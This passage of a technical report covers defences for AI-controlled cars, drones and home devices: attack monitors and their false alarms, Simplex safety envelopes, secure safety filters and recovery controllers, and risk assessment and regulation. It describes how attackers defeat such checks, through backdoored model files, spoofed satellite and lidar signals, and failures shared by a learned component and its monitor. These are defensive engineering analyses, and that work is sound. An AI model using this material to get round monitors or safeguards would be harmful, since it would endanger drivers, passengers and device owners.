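*1,000,000 / 1,000 = 1,000*

false alarms daily. If one car in this fleet comes under attack each day and the monitor always detects it, only one alarm in 1,001 is real. The manufacturer's staff would have to investigate about 1,000 harmless cases to find it. If each alarm made the car stop, there would be 365,000 unnecessary stops a year, some of them on motorways.

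For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise only one false alarm per million hours. A manufacturer would need about three million hours of driving without a false alarm to be 95% confident of such a rate. A test track can't provide that many hours, but the fleet drives them every three days. The manufacturer could therefore run the monitor in customers' cars first, recording its alarms without acting on them.

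Most monitors tested in research raise false alarms far more often than once per 1,000 hours. Those in the simulated car examined 1,000 samples a second, so a 1% false-alarm rate means ten false alarms a second, or 36,000 an hour. That is 36 million times the target rate, although the false alarms come in clusters, so there would be fewer separate incidents. A manufacturer would have to loosen the thresholds considerably, which would let attackers do more undetected than they could in the study. The 2% rate in the drone tests is also too high. Even if it means 2% of flights, a million flights a day would produce up to 20,000 false alarms.

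Requiring two monitors to agree reduces the number sharply. Suppose each has one false alarm in ten hours, and the car reacts only if both alarms occur within a second of each other. If they are independent, the rate of coincidences is

*0.1 × 0.1 × 2/3,600 ≈ 0.0000056 per hour*

or about one in 180,000 hours. In practice a pothole or a gust of wind can disturb both monitors at once, so the true rate would be higher. The car would also miss attacks that only one monitor detects, such as the missing messages in the table.

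### What to tell the user, and when

The right message to the driver depends on how much time is left. The road patches that Sato and colleagues designed usually took effect before a driver could take over, so even an alarm after 0.1 seconds would come too late. In such cases the car has to react by itself, for example by slowing down, and should give the driver one clear instruction, such as to take the steering wheel. An explanation of the suspected attack can wait until the car has stopped.

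A drone that drifts by 12 metres a minute gives its operator more time to react. The remote controller could display a message that the satellite position doesn't match the drone's movement and suggest landing. This wording is accurate whether the cause is an attacker or a faulty receiver, and the monitor usually can't distinguish between them. If nearly all alarms are false, a message that announces a cyberattack will mostly frighten people for no reason, and they may ignore the next one.

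If a camera has an altered model file or suspicious traffic, notifying the owner within minutes is usually soon enough. The notice should name the device, which the notices about Mirai infections did not do, and give one step that works, such as disconnecting the device. Email alone did not help the customers who received the Mirai notices, so a serious warning should also appear in the app or on the device and stay there until the owner responds. It should preferably come from the router or the manufacturer's server, because an intruder who controls the camera can suppress its messages.

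Weak signs, such as one unusual picture or a brief mismatch between predicted and measured values, don't justify interrupting anyone. The device can store them with the time and the sensor data, and send a summary to the manufacturer if the owner has agreed. If fifty cars reported the same mismatch on the same stretch of road, the manufacturer would have a good reason to send somebody to look at it.

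## Limiting the harm a deceived component can do

Engineers can limit the damage from attacks that set off no alarm, or that take effect before anyone can respond, by restricting what the learned component can do. For example, a heater with a mechanical temperature limit won't overheat, whatever command a deceived assistant sends.

### The Simplex arrangement

In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha published a paper called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It describes a way of combining two controllers so that a machine keeps the safety of one and gains the abilities of the other, as Crenshaw (2008) summarises it in a dissertation that Sha supervised. Engineers call the arrangement Simplex. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, list its three parts:

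- a high-performance controller, often a learned component, which does the actual job but comes with no guarantee
- a safe controller, which uses simple conventional methods and often does little more than bring the machine to a halt
- a safety monitor, which decides which of them controls the motors.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller doesn't have to be able to do the system's normal task. A drone may need a large vision model to follow one person through a crowd, but its safe controller only has to hover.

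The monitor checks whether the safe controller could still recover if the machine carried out the proposed command, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. It must hand over control while recovery is still possible. The Boeing 777 applies the same principle. Its normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that an older, simpler controller can handle.

For a simple machine, engineers can calculate a set of states from which the safe controller is certain to recover. The calculated set usually leaves out some states from which the machine could recover, so a monitor that relies on it sometimes intervenes unnecessarily. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this problem by giving a mobile robot several safe controllers and calculating the safe region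 while it drives. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and when a controller trained by imitation was driving.

For more complicated machines, engineers set a safety envelope directly, for example a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. Nesti and colleagues did this for a small rover. If the safe controller takes over 2 metres from an obstacle, the learned one might regain control only at 3 metres. Without this gap, the two could alternate many times a second.

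An intruder who has taken over the learned component's software must not be able to reach the monitor. Nesti and colleagues put a neural network and its monitor on one chip but separated them with a hypervisor, a small program that divides a processor into isolated parts. The network runs under Linux in one part. The monitor and the safe controller run in the other, which alone controls the sensors and motors. The monitor can switch to the safe controller if the network's output is dangerous or late. *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System*, from the University of Illinois, describes a similar division for autopilots.

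### A speed limit for a drone

Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall 5 metres away. It can brake at 4 m/s² and must keep a gap of 2 metres, so it has 3 metres in which to stop. With braking *a*, distance *d* and gap *g*, its speed *v* must satisfy

*v ≤ √(2a(d − g)) = √(2 × 4 × 3) ≈ 4.9 m/s*

This assumes that the brakes engage instantly. If they take a time *τ*, the drone first covers another *vτ* metres, and the condition becomes

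*vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ d − g*

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the limit falls to about 4.2 m/s. The monitor recalculates the limit as the drone approaches the wall, lowering it to 2.1 m/s at 3 metres. The same limit applies whether a printed pattern, a backdoor or a planted sign caused the learned component to propose a higher speed.

But the limit is only as reliable as the measurement of *d*. If an attacker adds 5 metres to every distance-sensor reading, the monitor will allow 7.2 m/s when the drone is actually 5 metres from the wall. The drone would then hit the wall at more than 4 m/s, even though the monitor was working as designed.

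The umbrella that Xie and colleagues used makes a drone's tracking box shrink, so a person-following drone that judged distance by the size of that box would overestimate it. A separate ultrasonic sensor would measure the actual distance to the umbrella. If the monitor always uses the shorter of the two independent readings, an attacker has to make both readings too long to cause a crash.

### When the envelope relies on false positions

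Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, showed this failure on a real drone. They used a safety filter, a relative of Simplex that changes a dangerous command as little as necessary instead of switching to another controller. In simplified form, the filter requires that

*h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)*

where *h* is the distance to a boundary and *γ* is the largest share of it that the drone may use up in one step. With *γ* at 2% and 20 steps a second, a drone 3 metres from the boundary can approach it at 1.2 m/s. At half a metre, it can approach at only 0.2 m/s.

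The drone had to fly a course inside a 6-by-6-metre square. The team gave the drone's control software two copies of each position and velocity reading and falsified one position reading in four ways. With the ordinary filter, the drone left the square when the team froze the reading, scaled it down to a quarter or shifted it by 1.5 metres, but random noise didn't drive it out.

The secure version treats any of the eight readings as possibly false. It leaves out each one in turn and calculates where the drone could be from the other seven and its recent movements. It then permits only commands that are safe for every plausible position. If no such command exists, the drone stops moving. With this filter, the drone returned to the square and resumed its course, although under the shift attack it kept further from one edge than necessary.

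The guarantee covers one false reading out of eight. If both position readings for the same direction are false, the velocities can't establish where the drone is. The test conditions were also favorable to the filter, because the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first and the team injected the attacks in software. Two satellite receivers on one drone would normally pick up the same spoofed signal, so a real attacker might falsify both at once. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) warns that redundancy checks fail when all the inputs appear consistent.

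### A simple obstacle detector behind a learned one

A car's monitor needs a way to find obstacles that doesn't rely on the learned component. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a conventional program that groups lidar points by their geometry. An earlier analysis proved that it detects any obstacle at distance *x* whose height *y* satisfies

*y ≥ kx + b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the program's settings. This determines how fast the car can safely drive. Suppose *k* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.3 metres. The program is then certain to detect an obstacle 1 metre high from 35 metres away, and one half a metre high from 10 metres. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of half a second, it can drive at about 64 km/h with a guarantee for the taller obstacle, but only at 30 km/h with a guarantee for both.

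The researchers tested the idea in the driving simulator CARLA. They recorded the learned driver's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, as if the model had missed it. Each result comes from ten runs:

| Controller | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
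| Learned component alone | 10 | 10 | 10.5 s |
| With checker | 0 | 1 | 15.3 s |
| With checker that uses lane positions | 0 | 7 | 15.1 s |

The plain checker prevented every collision, but it also made the car brake for an obstacle it would have passed safely. Each run ended when the car stopped, so a real car might have continued after a delay. The better version takes the lane positions from the learned component. It brakes only for obstacles in the car's own lane and releases the accelerator for those in the next lane.

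In another simulator, the checker sent the obstacle's location to a route planner so that the car could steer around it. The car completed 29 of 39 runs.

Using the learned lane positions creates a new weakness, as the researchers' own formulas show. Suppose a wrong lane position causes an accident on its own with a probability of 0.2, a missed obstacle does so with a probability of 0.9, and the wrong lane position misleads the checker half the time. If the learned component gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong, the chance of an accident is 92% without a checker, 20% with the plain checker and 56% with the one that uses lane positions. Bansal and colleagues exclude this double failure from their guarantee and argue that a car with wrong lane positions is unsafe anyway. That may be reasonable for accidental faults, but the road patches that Sato and colleagues designed corrupt lane detection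 on purpose, and an attacker could combine them with an attack that hides an obstacle.

The guarantee also holds only if the sensors work properly and obstacles stand still or move away. Laser pulses that remove an object from the lidar's data would therefore defeat the checker, as they defeated the conventional software in Sato and colleagues' test with the inflatable car.

### Steering limits in a car

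A limit on steering can give the driver more time, but it also restricts the bends that the car can take by itself. If the limit allows a sideways acceleration *a*, a car that starts out driving straight needs at least

*t = √(2s/a)*

seconds to move *s* metres sideways. In the highway scenarios of Sato and colleagues, the car crossed the lane line after 0.735 metres. A limit of 2 m/s² leaves the driver 0.86 seconds, which is too short. To leave 2.5 seconds, the limit would have to be about 0.24 m/s². At 108 km/h, the car could then follow only bends with a radius of at least 3.8 kilometres, compared with 450 metres under the looser limit.

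The manufacturer could instead limit how far the steering may deviate from the road's shape on a stored map. That allows normal bends and still catches a sudden swerve on a straight road. However, the car must know where it is on the map, so an attacker could get around the limit by spoofing satellite signals.

Limits on braking involve a similar compromise. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² for one second because of a phantom obstacle slows by 11 km/h, and the truck behind it can probably avoid a collision. Full braking at 8 m/s² for three seconds would slow the car by 86 km/h. But the car needs full braking when the obstacle is real. It could brake fully only when a second type of sensor confirms the obstacle, but this would make it more likely to miss real obstacles.

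Manufacturers can also separate the network for steering and brakes from the one for entertainment and phone connections. In 2015, Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers reached a Jeep's controls through its entertainment system. A gateway between the networks can let through only a short list of messages, such as requests for the current speed. It won't stop a false lane position from the car's own driving computer, since that computer has to send lane positions.

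### Recovery and safe stops

A safety envelope works without detecting an attack, but many recovery systems start only after an alarm. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) describes how a drone could recover from satellite spoofing that makes it descend. After the alarm, a recovery controller replaces the false readings with predictions from a physical model and flies the drone back to a safe height.

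In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) used a learned recovery controller instead. They trained it in simulation to obey the mission's limits, such as a minimum altitude and a boundary, while the vehicle's sensors were under attack. The controller also estimates the vehicle's state from earlier data to reduce the effect of false readings.

In 1,200 simulated missions with strong, sudden attacks, the system recovered the vehicle in 92.1% of cases, compared with 37.5% to 46% for five earlier methods. With slow attacks designed to avoid detection, it recovered the vehicle in 90.4% of cases, compared with 17% to 43% for the earlier methods. When the system failed, the vehicle ended up more than 5 metres from its target but didn't crash. Most failures of the earlier methods ended in collisions.

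The separate recovery controller accounted for much of the improvement. When the researchers corrected the sensor data the same way but kept the original controller, only 45.8% of the missions recovered. The original controller tends to overcompensate under attack.

A real drone recovered in 18 of 20 missions and a real rover in all 20, with no crashes. With so few missions, the drone's true recovery rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The system used up to 15% more processor time. It did worse when an attack affected two sensors at once, breaking at least one mission limit in 24% of simulated missions, compared with 13.5% for sudden attacks on a single sensor. Because the recovery controller is itself a trained model, it doesn't offer the kind of proof that a simple safe controller can.

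When a slow attack targets a whole group of drones, at least some of them need an independent position reference. If false signals shift every drone by the same amount, the distances between them stay correct, so the drones can't detect the attack by comparing themselves with their neighbours. In the simulations of *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), the position error grew to 3.6 metres over 400 seconds. Recovery limited the error to about 0.45 metres for drones with an independent reference, and to about 0.56 metres for the others, which measured their distances to those drones.

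A drone that has recovered from an attack still needs a safe place to land. Dash and colleagues point out that an automatic landing can put it in a dangerous place or in the attacker's hands. According to Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues, existing methods need safe areas chosen in advance, which may no longer be safe when the drone gets there. They propose that a language model choose the landing site from the camera image and that a separate program verify the choice. That program would be essential, because Burbano and colleagues misdirected such models with rooftop signs.

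Stopping a car safely takes time as well. From 100 km/h, gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes 14 seconds and 193 metres, and the car has to keep steering throughout. If an attack has deceived its lane detection, the car could use its motion sensors to follow the last trusted path. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured sideways acceleration would put it almost a metre off that path by the time it stops, possibly in the next lane. Braking twice as hard reduces this to 24 centimetres but makes a rear-end collision more likely.

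### Cut-offs, locks and networks in a home

A home can have safety envelopes that contain no software. Many heaters have a thermal cut-off, such as a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and opens the circuit at a fixed temperature. A calendar invitation like the one that turned on a boiler in Nassi and colleagues' study can't change that temperature, and neither can an intruder on the manufacturer's server.

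The cut-off must measure the temperature itself, because a limit in the thermostat's software fails if the smart sensor reports 15°C in a room that is at 30°C. An attacker could also switch the heating off in January, so the house needs a separate frost thermostat that turns it on at, for example, 5°C. These limits prevent fires and burst pipes, but an attacker could still cause a large energy bill. A 2-kilowatt heater uses 16 kilowatt-hours if it runs for eight hours. A mechanical one-hour timer would limit each use to 2 kilowatt-hours.

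A door lock can let the assistant lock the door but require a key or a code entered at the door to unlock it. Unlike a request for confirmation, this works even if the owner isn't paying attention. The restriction should be in the lock itself, because an intruder with access to the owner's account could change a setting in the assistant. With this restriction, the owner can't let a visitor in remotely. An unwanted command to lock can also do harm, so the inside handle should always open the door mechanically.

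If the owner puts cameras and vacuums on a separate Wi-Fi network with its own password, an intruder on a vacuum can't directly reach the laptop or the lock. The flaw in Shark's vacuums exposed Wi-Fi passwords, and a password for an isolated network is much less useful to a thief. But the same assistant account may still control devices on both networks over the internet, so separating them doesn't help if the attacker controls that account.

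### Stops that an attacker can provoke

A checker that stops the vehicle for any solid object is easy to trigger, because the attacker doesn't have to deceive a neural network and may need only a cardboard box or a few mirror tiles. A brief stop is harmless on an empty test road but could cause a collision on a motorway. A delivery drone that lands whenever its monitor intervenes is easy to steal.

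The monitor could wait for a second reading before it acts, but this leaves less time to brake. An extra delay of 0.2 seconds would lower the drone's speed limit at 5 metres from 4.2 to 3.6 m/s. Slowing down first, as Bansal and colleagues' car does for obstacles beside its lane, makes a false alarm less disruptive, but an attacker could still slow the same car repeatedly.

### Faults that disable both parts

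The calculation that makes Simplex attractive assumes that the learned component and the checker fail independently. If the learned component makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of situations and the checker misses 0.1% of those mistakes, both fail in one in 100,000 situations. But if a tenth of the dangerous mistakes have a cause that also disables the checker, such as a false signal to a sensor they share, both fail in about one in 1,000.

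An attacker will look for a common cause that can make both the AI component and its checker fail. The two may share sensors, a power supply, a clock or a software update. An isolated checker with its own sensor removes some of these common causes but needs extra hardware. The limit it enforces can still be wrong, for example if the manufacturer measured the brakes on a dry road and the car is driving on ice.

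### Harm without movement

A speed limit doesn't stop a robot vacuum from recording a conversation, but limiting the data it can send can help somewhat. If separate hardware let the vacuum send only 1 megabyte a day, neither an intruder nor the owner could watch live video, but an intruder could still take a floor plan or ten compressed photographs. Leaving out the microphone prevents an intruder from using one to record speech, even if they control the vacuum's software.

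An envelope also can't prevent harm from inaction, such as when a camera fails to report a burglar. The owner can add a door contact or a plain infrared motion sensor that sets off the siren regardless of what the camera detects. Pets will also trigger the motion sensor, which is one reason people buy cameras with a learned component.

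## Security assessment and legal duties before sale

A manufacturer has to choose signature checks, steering limits and other safeguards before it sells a product. Carmakers usually start with a threat assessment under ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard that Nassi and colleagues adapted for their study of Google's assistants. Assessors combine an attack's impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, but they don't have to consider whether the driver would notice the attack. The product-security laws now in force in Europe, Britain and the United States don't require this either, and they don't prescribe tests of the AI model.

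### An altered lane-keeping model

Suppose a car loads its lane-keeping model without checking a signature. A mechanic buys a unit of the same type, extracts the model, adds a backdoor that reacts to a certain road marking, and installs the altered file during a service. The car could later steer into oncoming traffic and kill people, so the impact is severe, the highest of four levels.

To rate feasibility, the assessors add up points for five factors, and a higher total means a more difficult attack. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list the standard's example values. Up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Plausible scores for the altered model would be:

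| Factor | Mechanic, no signature check | Stranger, no signature check | Mechanic, with signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the car | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
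| Total | 18 | 24 | 31 |
| Feasibility | Medium | Low | Very low |
| Risk value | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The risk rating is normally based on the easiest attack path, so without a signature check it is 4. Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson (2021), in *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0*, consider values of 1 or 2 acceptable in most cases. The manufacturer would therefore sign the model file together with its labels and thresholds, and have a separate chip limit the steering. Because the mechanic would then have to bypass the signature check, for instance by fault injection, the risk would fall to 2. But Lautenbach and colleagues' proposed risk matrix is stricter than the standard's example. It would rate the three cases 5, 4 and 3, so the manufacturer would have to do more to reduce the risk.

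The 31 points also depend on the bypass being new. If somebody publishes a way around the check, the next attacker might again need only a month, mostly to train the backdoor. The total would fall back to 18 and the risk would return to 4. Breier and Hou therefore do not count a chip as resistant to hardware attacks until the manufacturer has evidence that it is.

The standard offers two other ways to rate feasibility, and both rate every attack that needs physical access as very low. One of them multiplies four values for the attack's conditions by 8.22. Breier and Hou calculate that a physical attack can score at most

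*8.22 × 0.20 × 0.556 ≈ 0.91*

and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. The mechanic's attack on the unprotected car would then have a risk value of 2 instead of 4. A manufacturer could thus make this risk look acceptable without changing anything in the car.

### Whether the driver's chance to react counts

Engineers who deal with accidental faults do consider the driver. Under ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, they rate each hazard by severity (0 to 3), how often the driving situation occurs (0 to 4), and controllability (0 to 3), meaning whether an average driver could avoid the harm. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), a total of 6 or less requires no special safety level, and totals of 7 to 10 correspond to levels A to D, with D the strictest.

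A lane departure with a severity of 3 in a very common situation gets 7 points before controllability is counted. Controllability adds 1 point if most drivers could easily correct the departure, which gives level B, and 3 points if they could hardly ever correct it, which gives level D.

ISO 26262 also defines a latent fault as one that no safety mechanism detects and the driver doesn't perceive within a set time. The target at level D is to keep at least 90% of the relevant hardware faults from staying latent. This target applies to random hardware faults, so an altered model file doesn't count towards it. Failure mode and effects analysis, another common safety method, includes a rating for how likely a fault is to be detected.

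Security methods treat controllability less consistently. *A Systematic Review of Threat Analysis and Risk* describes it as optional. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) explain in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* that EVITA, a method from a European research project, adds controllability to safety risks, while HEAVENS 2.0 has no such factor. However, EVITA's separate scale for operational impact gives an attack a lower score if it goes unnoticed. An effect that the driver can't discern scores 1, and one that the driver is aware of scores 2.

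Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025), in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, discuss TARA+, an extension that adds driver controllability. TARA+ doesn't suit driverless cars, so their own method accounts for the level of automation and for remote operators.

Even controllability doesn't fully cover unnoticed attacks. A driver might easily correct a slow drift after a warning but not notice it without one, so the rating depends on which case the assessors assume. The rating for how often a situation occurs is also less useful against an attacker, who can wait for a dangerous moment, such as when a truck is oncoming.

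ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, propose including detection in the risk value:

*R = 1 + I · F · E*

Here *I* is the impact, *F* the feasibility and *E* the share of attacked samples that the best monitor misses. The standard's method gives a risk of 5 to both their hidden attack on a car's reported lane position and a crude attack that sends random values. The new formula gives the hidden attack 4.91 and the crude one 1.01.

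The crude attack gets a low score on the assumption that an alarm prevents the harm, but in the simulation the car still went far off course. An alarm should lower the risk value only if the car or the driver can act on it in time.

Assessors could adapt the formula to drivers by defining *E* as the share of accidents that drivers fail to prevent. For the simulated drivers in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, *E* would be 0.225 at a reaction time of 1.0 second and 0.6 at 3.5 seconds. An attack with a risk value of 5 would then score 1.9 with the faster drivers and 3.4 with the slower ones. Under the standard's basic calculation, a steering limit that gives the driver more time would lower the risk value only if the assessors lowered the impact.

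### Rules for cars

Many countries require type approval, an official permission to sell a vehicle model. To get this approval, UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to have a system for managing cybersecurity throughout the vehicle's life, and UN Regulation 156 requires a similar system for software updates. Benyahya and colleagues note that manufacturers must renew the certificates for both systems every three years. The EU has applied the two regulations to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

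Under Regulation 155, manufacturers must assess the risks, test whether their security measures work, monitor attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. An annex lists threats they must consider, including manipulated sensor readings, for example from a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. It does not list patterns that mislead a vision model. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect updates, including new model files, against tampering. Neither regulation sets a fixed number of years for security updates.

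A US Department of Commerce rule, in force since March 2025, bans certain communication hardware and software, and software for automated driving, in connected vehicles if the supplier is linked to China or Russia. The ban starts with model year 2027 for software and 2030 for hardware. It covers driving software only for systems that can perform the whole driving task, so it leaves out lane keeping that a driver supervises.

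### Rules for home devices and drones

The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains that this includes the servers needed for remote control of a smart home device. Motor vehicles are exempt, but aftermarket software may not be, so the Act would probably cover a device like comma's if the company sold it in the EU. The aviation exemption applies to certified products, so the Act probably covers most consumer drones too.

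Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess cybersecurity risks, test their products regularly, provide secure updates and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. The Act classes cameras, smart locks and voice assistants as important products. Their manufacturers can certify conformity themselves only if they follow recognised standards or certification schemes. Otherwise, an outside body must assess conformity.

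The duty to report started earlier, on 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms. It covers actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available for a vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

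Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* adds that manufacturers must inform affected users. The reporting duty covers products already on the market, but the Act's other duties will apply to products sold before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them. Many cameras already installed in homes will therefore never be subject to the rules on updates and support.

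The 24-hour reporting deadline doesn't start if nobody notices the attack. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a manufacturer counts as aware once it is reasonably certain, and that a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence. Even if the reporting duty had already applied in the summer, SharkNinja would probably not have had to report the flaw in its vacuums as actively exploited, because tokay0 tried it only on devices he owned.

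Since 1 August 2025, the EU's radio-equipment rules have required internet-connected wireless products to protect networks, personal data and payments. Manufacturers can comply by following standards that include secure updates. Britain's rules for connected consumer products, in force since 29 April 2024, are narrower. They ban universal default passwords and require manufacturers to provide a contact for reporting flaws and to publish how long they will supply security updates. They don't set a minimum period for those updates.

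US restrictions on drones mainly concern where they come from. In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added new foreign-made drones to its Covered List, a register of equipment it considers a national security risk. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that listed devices can't get the authorisation they need for sale, while models authorised earlier may still be sold. TV Tech's *FCC Exempts Some Drones, Accessories From Import Ban on Foreign-Made UAVs* reports that exemptions for some drones run until 1 January 2027 and that owners may keep using their existing drones. The FCC later exempted small toy drones without cameras, satellite navigation or an internet connection, according to National Law Review's *FCC Narrows Foreign Drone Restrictions with Toy Exception*.

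On 17 July 2026, the FCC proposed banning imports of drones and surveillance cameras from nine companies, including models it had already authorised. sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) notes that this was only a proposal and would not stop owners from flying their drones. None of these measures shows whether a permitted drone would follow a patterned umbrella. An American drone with the same tracking model as a banned one would have the same weakness.

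### Rules and guidance for AI

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring tests of the model. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems must test them and protect them against poisoned training data, altered models and misleading inputs. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An ordinary doorbell camera or home hub probably isn't high-risk, and the Act leaves cars mainly to vehicle law.

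The duties compare as follows:

| Rules | Tests of the model itself | Secure updates | Incident reports | Support period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | None specified, only tests of security measures | Part of the risk assessment | At least yearly | No fixed length |
| UN Regulation 156 | No | Yes | No | No fixed length |
| Cyber Resilience Act | None specified, only product security tests | From December 2027 | Since September 2026 | Usually at least five years, from December 2027 |
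| EU radio-equipment rules | No | Yes, through standards | No | No |
| British product rules | No | No | No | Must be published, no minimum |
| US connected-vehicle rule | No | No | No | No |
| US drone restrictions | No | No | No | No |
| AI Act, high-risk systems only | Yes, once the duties apply | Not a separate duty | Yes, for serious incidents | No fixed length |

Several standards and guides are more specific but voluntary. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends functional safety to AI in vehicles and covers the data, training, testing and monitoring of a model. It deals with errors caused by flaws in the data or model and leaves deliberate attacks mainly to ISO/SAE 21434. A road repair that misleads a lane-detection model by accident can look like a patch that an attacker designed to mislead it, so safety and security teams could share many of their tests.

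In January 2026, the European standards body ETSI published EN 304 223, a set of basic security requirements for AI. It calls for security testing of models before release. In March 2025, the US standards agency NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to attacks and defences. It warns that existing defences have serious limitations. A NIST draft of December 2025 applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI.

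### Separate tests for learned components

General security rules may well be enough, because attackers usually get in by ordinary means. Of the ten published attacks on car components that Breier and Hou examined, seven used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four attacked a cryptographic calculation. The faults at DJI, SharkNinja and Unitree were ordinary too. A general duty to assess risks can also cover new attacks, whereas a fixed list of test patterns would soon be out of date, and manufacturers could train their models to pass it. The Cyber Resilience Act's explanatory text already lists data poisoning and adversarial attacks among the risks that manufacturers of high-risk AI products should consider.

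However, a camera could satisfy every product-security rule in the table and still miss a burglar wearing a jacket with a pattern designed to fool it. Under general rules, the manufacturer has to think of such attacks, and many product teams may lack the knowledge to do so. *FRAME* (2025) offers a way of rating attacks on machine learning for system owners who aren't experts in them.

The usual ratings may also be too crude for an AI model. Schröder and Breier, cited by Breier and Hou, concluded that a single value can't express the effort needed to attack a driving model. Benyahya and colleagues describe a method that adds a factor for the AI's robustness but makes the calculations more complicated.

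Specific tests would cost time. To show with 95% confidence that a pattern works in fewer than 1% of approaches, a car would have to withstand it about 299 times in a row, since

*0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 5%*

Ten patterns in three kinds of light would require 8,970 approaches, or about 300 hours at two minutes each. The manufacturer would have to repeat at least some of them whenever it changed the model. A carmaker can afford this testing, but the maker of a cheap doorbell might have to rely on recorded video and a smaller sample.

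Specific tests for unnoticed attacks seem justified at least for cars, where an AI error can kill. The tests should use the finished product, because success rates from research models can be badly misleading, as they were for the sign-hiding attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on production cars. The law could require manufacturers to let outside testers adapt their attack patterns to the car's defences, and to give the approval authority the results, including how often drivers noticed in time. A fixed pass mark could be set later, once there are enough results to choose a sensible one.
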